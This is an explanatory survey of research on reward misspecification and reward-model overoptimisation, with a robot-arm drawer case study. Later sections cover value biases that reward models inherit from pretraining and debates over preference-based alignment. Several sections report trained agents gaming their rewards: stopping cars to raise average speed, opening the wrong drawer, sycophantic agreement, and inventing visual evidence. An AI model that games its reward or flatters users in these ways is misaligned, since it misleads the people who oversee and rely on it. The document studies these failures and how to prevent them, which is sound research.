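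## What happens when an agent is optimised against such a reward?

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores highly by mistake. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this with nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They compared the proxy (the reward used in training) with the true reward, which expressed what they wanted. In one traffic simulation, the true reward favoured short journeys and the proxy favoured a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge a car onto a busy motorway, while larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but kept the passengers in the stopped car from continuing their journey.

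With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a high correlation gave little protection against such a fall.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's return but lowers the true return. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, but its proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always or never cleans each room, this proxy is unhackable. But a robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. Switching to cleaning only the attic would raise the proxy return to 1 and lower the true return to 1. Skalse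 and colleagues proved that once such random policies are allowed, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this standard is too strict to separate good proxies from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition conservative, because it ignores how far training goes.

### How far to optimise

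Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of going further. A large reward model played the part of human raters, and smaller reward models learned from its comparisons. The researchers then optimised language models against the small models and tracked the large model's score, which served as the true reward. It rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. When they simply picked the best of n answers, the gain in true reward followed

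R = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gain would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and would be gone at d = 4. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

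The best distance also depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles that logarithm, so developers could usefully let the policy move twice as far in KL divergence, but the gain would rise by only about 41 per cent.

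### Accurate on average

A reward model's average error on recorded behaviour is a poor guide to its accuracy on the behaviour that training will make common. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable true return.

Suppose a robot arm pulls the drawer off its runners in one attempt in 1,000, and the reward model scores this 1 when it should score 0. Every other attempt correctly gets 0.5. The average error is only 0.001, but under the KL-regularised formula with β = 20, accidents would make up 96 per cent of the optimised policy's attempts. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a learned reward by the true return of the policy it produces. *Optimal Use of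 Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives another small example, in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

Sometimes the damage is obvious to anyone who measures the true success rate. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot had to assemble a nut, with an unmodified vision-language model as its only source of reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often signalled success too early.

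### Success and failure rising together

Luo and colleagues found a case where the success rate doesn't reveal the problem. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. An upper drawer was already partly open, and they counted a wrong-drawer failure when the arm pulled that one more than 20 millimetres further and did not complete the task. They trained the same starting policy with different rewards, using 5,040 attempts per run. Some runs used Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the video as the reward, while others, for comparison, used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

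They then tested several of the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each reward.

| Reward used in training | Success (simulator) | Wrong drawer (simulator) | Success (real arm) | Wrong drawer (real arm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Simulator's measure | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23% | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |

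Training on Robometer raised success in the simulator by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's measure raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. Success and wrong-drawer failures both rose in all five Robometer runs and all three RoboReward runs. On the real arm, Robometer training nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures, although success also rose.

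Robometer's published training method had the same problem. It adds progress scores and stops an attempt when the model detects success. In a related set of drawer attempts, the model detected success in 89 per cent of failures involving the wrong drawer but only 73 per cent of real successes.

### Why the wrong drawer gained

The KL-regularised formula explains the result. It multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(β · r), so an outcome becomes more common as long as its score is above the current average, even if success scores higher.

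Suppose an untrained arm has three possible outcomes, with the illustrative scores below. The average score before training is 0.29.

| Outcome | Score | Before training | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opens | 0.65 | 20% | 36% | 56% | 78% |
| Upper drawer opens | 0.60 | 15% | 25% | 33% | 22% |
| Neither opens | 0.10 | 65% | 39% | 12% | Under 0.1% |

At first, the agent opens each drawer more often, and fewer attempts open neither. The upper drawer's share starts to fall only when the average score passes 0.60. If the reward model had correctly given the upper drawer a score of 0.10, that drawer's share would have fallen to 4 per cent at β = 5, and the success rate would have reached 80 per cent.

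Robometer's real scores had the same pattern. For the starting policy, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Luo and colleagues also compared results on the same test scenes before and after training, using a different starting policy. In 302 cases, the policy opened neither drawer far enough before training but succeeded afterwards. In another 189, it went from opening neither drawer far enough to a wrong-drawer failure.

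If the wrong drawer scores higher than the right one, stronger optimisation eventually reduces success too. If the upper drawer in the example scored 0.70, success would rise to 46 per cent at β = 5 and then fall to 15 per cent at β = 40. Gao and colleagues measured this same rise and fall. Luo and colleagues saw the fall when they trained a simpler policy that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise for the arm's controller. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

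### How a good overall score hid the problem

AUROC, a common measure of a reward model's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, but it fell to 0.539, close to guessing, when successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures.

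The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17 per cent, involved the wrong drawer. The AUROC for the other failures was 0.914, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Most failures were easy to recognise because the arm had achieved very little. Training reduced exactly these failures, so the rarer kind that Robometer could hardly recognise became more important.

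Luo and colleagues then rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every kind of attempt averaged below 0.02, so Robometer's scores did depend on the type of task. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer apparently detected that a drawer had opened, but not which one.

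### A prediction made in advance

Luo and colleagues tested whether their explanation, which fit past results, could also predict new ones. They used a task where the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. The prediction therefore depended on which of the two scored higher.

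Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position. When the decoy was nearly the same red, position affected the score more than the difference between the cubes did. The researchers predicted that training would lead to more stacks made with the decoy only if the decoy was nearly red and in the second position in every training attempt.

| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted increase? | Decoy stacks before training | After training |
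|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. Where both decoys appeared, Robometer's low scores for stacking a blue cube outweighed its bias towards the second position, and the policy learned to choose the first position for both. Success reached 88 per cent in the second arrangement and 84 per cent in the third. The same reward model was therefore harmful or useful depending on where the cubes stood, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

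### A check before training

Developers can apply the same reasoning before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. This check was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, about a tenth or less of a training run. A person could label that many videos of a real robot.

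The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Reweighting the starting policy's attempts predicted that Robometer training would raise success by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2, while the average increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Training also creates behaviour that the starting policy never produced. The check can't score that behaviour, so it would probably have missed the NetHack agent's trick of hallucinating the oracle. It also covers only the failures that somebody thinks to look for.

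A failed check is a reason to change the reward, because gentler training only delays the problem. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of training and kept rising at every later measurement.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' fix removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the system restores the recorded states and returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. It then re-renders the video for Robometer to score. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new video shows that drawer in its original position and the middle one still shut. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the score for successes hardly changed.

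Training on the re-rendered videos raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own measure. On the real arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 11 per cent of trials, compared with 24 per cent after ordinary Robometer training. In the stacking arrangement where training had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. Rendering the videos again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

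Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, cut the number of successes to 25. The starting policy had succeeded 88 times, but in 85 of those attempts it had nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre.

Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore an earlier state and move objects separately. The real arm benefited only because its policy had trained in simulation. A robot that learns in a real kitchen has no simulator state to restore, and editing its videos to put objects back would introduce new errors. Re-rendering also hides damage to anything the instruction doesn't mention. If the arm opens the middle drawer and knocks a cup off the chest, the re-rendered video shows the cup back in place. A designer who cares about the cup would need a separate penalty.

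### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should make each mistake harder to exploit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that such ensembles reduced overoptimisation of language models. They worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed. But some kinds of reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

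Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much shared error matters. If each of J models has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the ensemble's error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With ten uncorrelated models, the variance falls to 10% of its original size. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 55%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%.

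Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal a shared error either. If every model scores the wrong drawer 0.5 too high, their scores are the same as if that outcome deserved 0.5 more. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that enlarging an ensemble whose models share a bias brings the trained policy closer to the one that suits the bias.

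An ensemble of Robometer and RoboReward would probably not have prevented the drawer problem. RoboReward gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. Averaging the two models' scores gives 0.78 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.56 overall, so the ensemble would fail the check too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward of a language model trained against several evaluators also eventually rose while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

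### Learning from the right failures

Labelled failures gave better results. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 simulated drawer attempts, 91 of them successful. Many of the attempts came from policies already optimised against learned rewards, so the data included failures that such training produces. They then used the classifier as the reward for their second starting policy. Success rose by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score did not improve results further.

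The classifier works for only one task, and its 384 labels came from a simulator. A person could provide that many labels, so training such a classifier is realistic for an important task. For general reward models, Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. Robometer's training data already included many failed attempts, so just adding more failures may not be enough.

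### Does the same thing happen to language models?

The same formula applies to language models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) had already used it to explain why training can make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In that paper, an answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. With only two outcomes, scoring above the average means scoring above the other outcome, so under weak optimisation agreement grows only if the reward model scores it higher than correction on average. The drawer task had a third, low-scoring outcome that brought down the average, so the wrong drawer could become more likely without outscoring success.

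The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had another model write several answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement increased on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but selecting among finished answers is a weaker test than the robot experiments, in which training changed the policy.

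Very strong optimisation can reverse the prediction. A few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can eventually dominate even if agreeing answers score worse on average. Language models can also learn new ways to get high scores from a judge, as happened with rubrics, which a check of the starting model's answers would miss. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore looks for failures after training, using a measure that separates those caused by reinforcement learning from those the starting model already had. In one example, a model answers a question about a chart correctly but invents the visual evidence for its answer.

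Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. If all agreeing answers scored 0.3 more than all corrections, a penalty of 0.3 would be just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. They prove that the right penalty prevents the increase while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also requires a detector to tell when an answer agrees with the user, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, the detector might mistake polite hedging for disagreement.

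## Whose values does a reward taken from a pretrained model carry?

Developers build most reward models for language from a pretrained language model, called the base model. They replace its next-word predictions with a single score and train it on preference comparisons. They intend the comparisons to determine which answers score well, but the choice of base model also affects the scores.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a method from a 2025 study by some of the same researchers. In the 2025 study, two reward models came from one developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but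 the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest.

The new study used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the best. To measure values, Christian and colleagues used psychologists' lists of words for agency and communion. Agency words are about individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion words are about relationships (love, family, friends). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

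The difference was also relative, since communion words were more common than agency words among the highest-scoring tokens of both models. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

A second word list, covering moral concepts, gave a less clear result. When the question was about the best thing, words for authority and fairness ranked higher with Llama, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher with Gemma. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way when the question was about the worst thing, so those three may reflect how readily a model uses certain words rather than what it treats as good.

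### Tracing the difference to pretraining

The researchers put the same questions to two of the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and ranked 82 nouns by the probability each model gave them as an answer. They found the same split between agency and communion, even in the versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the split did not come from the preference comparisons.

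The formula for KL-regularised training, run backwards, allows a more direct comparison. It takes two policies and gives the reward that would turn one into the other:

r(x) = (1/β) · log(π_Llama(x) / π_Gemma(x)) + constant

The formula expresses the differences between Llama and Gemma as a reward, though nobody made Llama by training Gemma on that reward.

The plain log-ratio has a flaw, because it is largest for tokens that neither model would write. If Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is 6.9. A word whose probability rises from 10 per cent in Gemma to 50 per cent in Llama has a log-ratio of only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, so the word scores 0.48 and the meaningless token about 0.000003. To test this measure, they trained a copy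 of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". Those ten words scored highest.

It ranked "Freedom" first of the 85,517 tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

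### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues tested whether training removes the difference by building their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Scores in the Gemma-based model rose for words like "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while scores in the Llama-based model rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

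With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the difference, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome most of it. At Lambert's price for human comparisons, that many would cost at least $100,000. The source of the data mattered little.

This figure applies to two small base models and one pair of values. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and training on 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between the Qwen-based models and the others. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

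A base model can affect the result twice, because developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same model family. Suppose a language model answers "Freedom" twice as often as "Love", and a reward model with the same leaning scores "Freedom" 0.5 higher. After training with β = 2, where β multiplies the reward, the policy answers "Freedom" 5.4 times as often as "Love". A stronger KL penalty would weaken the reward's effect but would not remove the language model's original two-to-one preference.

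Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in language models' tact. The models had to choose what to tell someone about, for example, a cake that deserved one star. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much importance each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained Qwen and Llama on two feedback datasets with two training methods. These estimates changed most in the first quarter of training. They also depended on the dataset, but the two base models did not converge. Each run made only one pass through the data, so longer training might have brought the models closer.

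### What a one-word answer can show

Scoring every token gives a complete ranking for one question, with no sampling error, so it shows exactly which one-word answer training would favour. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens and found similar patterns, so the result is probably not limited to single words.

Few people ask an assistant to name the greatest thing ever, and a ranking of single words does not show how a reward model would score answers to more typical questions. For example, someone may ask whether an elderly parent who wants to live alone should move in with the family, and a good answer has to weigh freedom against family in that particular case. Christian and colleagues also did not train any language models on the ten reward models, so the effect on an assistant's advice remains an inference.

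### Whose opinions?

Opinion surveys can be used to compare a reward model's values with those of actual groups of people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven public reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion polls. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages with the Boltzmann formula and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst match was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

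Earlier work on language models had found nearly the opposite. According to *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes. The two studies tested different kinds of model, and Elle's method may explain part of the contrast. It turns reward scores into percentages, so scores of 2 and 0 become 88 and 12 per cent, but scores of 0.2 and 0 become 55 and 45. A reward model whose scores are close together will therefore seem to match whichever groups are most evenly divided.

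Elle also tried telling the reward models whose views to represent, for example by asking for an answer as if from a woman. This hardly changed how well the models matched those views, and most matched them better without the instruction. The seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

In the best-known result on culture, five GPT models gave answers that most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the prompt specified. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this result.

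Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested newer models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries. They asked each question in the local language, then tried three ways of mentioning a country. The table shows how far each prompt moved the answers towards those of real respondents, compared with the model's ordinary answers in English. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved away from those of real respondents.

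| Model | Local language only | "The user is from this country" | "Answer as a person from there" | "Predict how a person from there would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

For three of the four models, asking for a prediction worked best. These models had more information about other countries' values than their ordinary answers showed. Their predictions were still far from perfect, and GPT-5.4's average distance fell only from 0.343 to 0.270. Some distance was unavoidable because each prompt produced one answer, and no single answer can match a divided population. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and small on trust in institutions and democracy.

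Switching languages changes a model's answers but doesn't reliably make them more representative. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote for a position, against it, and neutrally, and the researchers measured where the neutral texts fell between the two sides. Language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12 per cent. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and the pattern did not match cultural values any better than chance. All the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the effect may come from the translations.

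### Do the answers survive rewording?

Only 12 per cent of the variation in that study was systematic. The other 88 per cent came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language, so a single answer is poor evidence of a model's position.

Survey questions have the same problem. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that every tested model's answers to World Values Survey questions changed when the questions were paraphrased or the options reordered, though larger models were more stable. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 appeared 2.1 points further right on economics in one language than in another. This difference disappeared when the questionnaire was paraphrased, but other models then showed differences that had not appeared with the official wording.

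Choices between two options are more stable, but they depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million such choices from five models, posing each choice either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Paraphrasing had little effect, but the writing task changed many rankings. It also changed the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, by a factor of 2.47 in the median case. If a model treated one life in one region as worth two in another, a change of that size would make it worth about five or about 0.8, depending on the direction. The broad order of outcomes mostly stayed the same.

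When asked without any context, all five models ranked countries of the Global North relatively higher than they did across all the conditions. A developer who checks a judging model with bare questions may therefore see different values from the ones it applies when scoring news articles.

With a fixed prompt, models can be very consistent, which creates a different problem when experts disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of these cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model, asked ten times, gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82 per cent of cases, and it was no less consistent where physicians disagreed. Most models' priorities were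 within the range of the physicians'. But patients who see different doctors get different judgements, while one widely used model would apply its own priorities to everybody. A reward model with a fixed preference in such cases would train that uniformity into other models.

### Knowledge, opinion and standard

The evidence so far doesn't separate three things that a model may supply. Suppose a household robot putting away laundry must decide whether to open a bedroom drawer without asking.

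| What the model supplies | A question that asks for it | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what people value | Would the people who live here mind? | Ask them, or compare predictions with surveys |
| A typical opinion | Is it all right to open the drawer? | Compare it with the opinions of different groups |
| A justified standard | What rule should the robot follow, and why? | Examine the reasons, and whether those affected could accept them |

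Wedgwood and colleagues found that a model's ordinary answer was often further from a country's views than its prediction of them, so the opinions a model expresses can differ from what it has learned about people's opinions. The endogenous reward, which ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them, comes closest to a typical opinion, as do moral classifiers trained on judgements that most people share.

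Neither knowledge nor opinion is a standard. If a model correctly predicts that 60 per cent of people would not mind, the robot still needs a reason to disregard the other 40 per cent. A rule such as "ask before opening anything private" provides a standard, and knowledge helps the robot apply it by recognising what this household considers private. When developers write a constitution, they choose the standard themselves and rely on the model to interpret it.

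### Values as a reward to be recovered

Much of reward learning assumes that the right target is already in people's heads, in the form of a reward or utility function, and that the task is to infer it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this the preferentist approach and set out the case for it before arguing against it. A classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. A theorem by Harsanyi extends this to groups. If every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then its utility must be a weighted sum:

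U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a fair judge would imagine being equally likely to be any of the people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a reward function can fully represent human values. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find neither better. If the two options were exactly equal, a small pay rise in one country would settle the choice, but often it wouldn't. Giving each option a single number can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A reward for each state also can't express the value of keeping a promise unless the state records that someone made one. Preferences also change over time and depend on reasons that a ranking leaves out.

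Later papers add objections about the data. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that training on human feedback treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the preferences stay fixed after collection while people and societies change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while using a system. A system that shapes what its users want could satisfy them without respecting their choices.

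### Norms that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate these norms. A good general-purpose assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants. It would help with a hard choice such as emigration without pretending that one option is best, and it would refuse to harm others.

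They argue that current training already works somewhat like this. A rater who marks an answer as more helpful is judging it as an example of good assistance rather than stating a wish about their own life. On this view, comparisons are evidence about a norm, and developers misdescribe them by calling them human preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. Opening the middle drawer is also a narrow task. They also grant that an agent might avoid some of the dangers of maximising a utility function if it stays uncertain about that function, as in an assistance game. Their objection is strongest for assistants that work across many parts of a person's life.

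A defender of preferences can reply that a utility function over whole histories, unlike a reward for each state, can take promises into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, but answer that such functions are too flexible. For example, one such function rewards whatever the person did, like the greedy pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Considering only people who make good use of limited time and thought might rule out such explanations, but this adds another assumption about people.

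Using norms also requires somebody to decide whose norms count, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some social norms are oppressive. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a minimum standard based on what people want on reflection, such as accuracy instead of flattery, but people may disagree about that standard too. Reinforcement learning also still needs a numerical score for each answer. If a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model both score answers for "good assistance", their difference over freedom and love could reappear in how they interpret that norm.

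### The reasons behind a value

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, still wants to recover people's values, but argues that a single utility function loses their structure. People value many things because they lead to something else. For example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. A utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and staying well, but not that she values the vaccination because it helps her stay well.

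De Font-Reaulx's formula keeps the two apart. The value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference it makes, in the person's own view, to other things they care about. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and staying well 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated has no value in itself, so

V(vaccinated) = 0 + (0.05 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.5

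If she learned that she was already immune, the value of vaccination would fall to zero, but an agent that had learned only "vaccination is worth 1.5" would still take her to the clinic.

The structure also helps with situations that nobody has demonstrated. De Font-Reaulx has never seen a given stranger near a scorpion, but is confident that the stranger would not want one in the bedroom because it would threaten their health. An agent could make the same inference if it had learned what people fundamentally care about and what scorpions do. Language models contain a great deal of this knowledge, but the agent would also need to know what this particular person believes.

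This objection is less serious for reward learning than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' because a designer can, as de Font-Reaulx suggests, put the basic values in the reward function and the causal beliefs in a separate model of the world. The designer must still decide which beliefs to use. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. An agent could serve the wish they have or the wish they would have if they knew the facts, and no amount of data about the smoker can show which one it should serve. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' norms for a good assistant, the agent would explain the risk and let the smoker decide.
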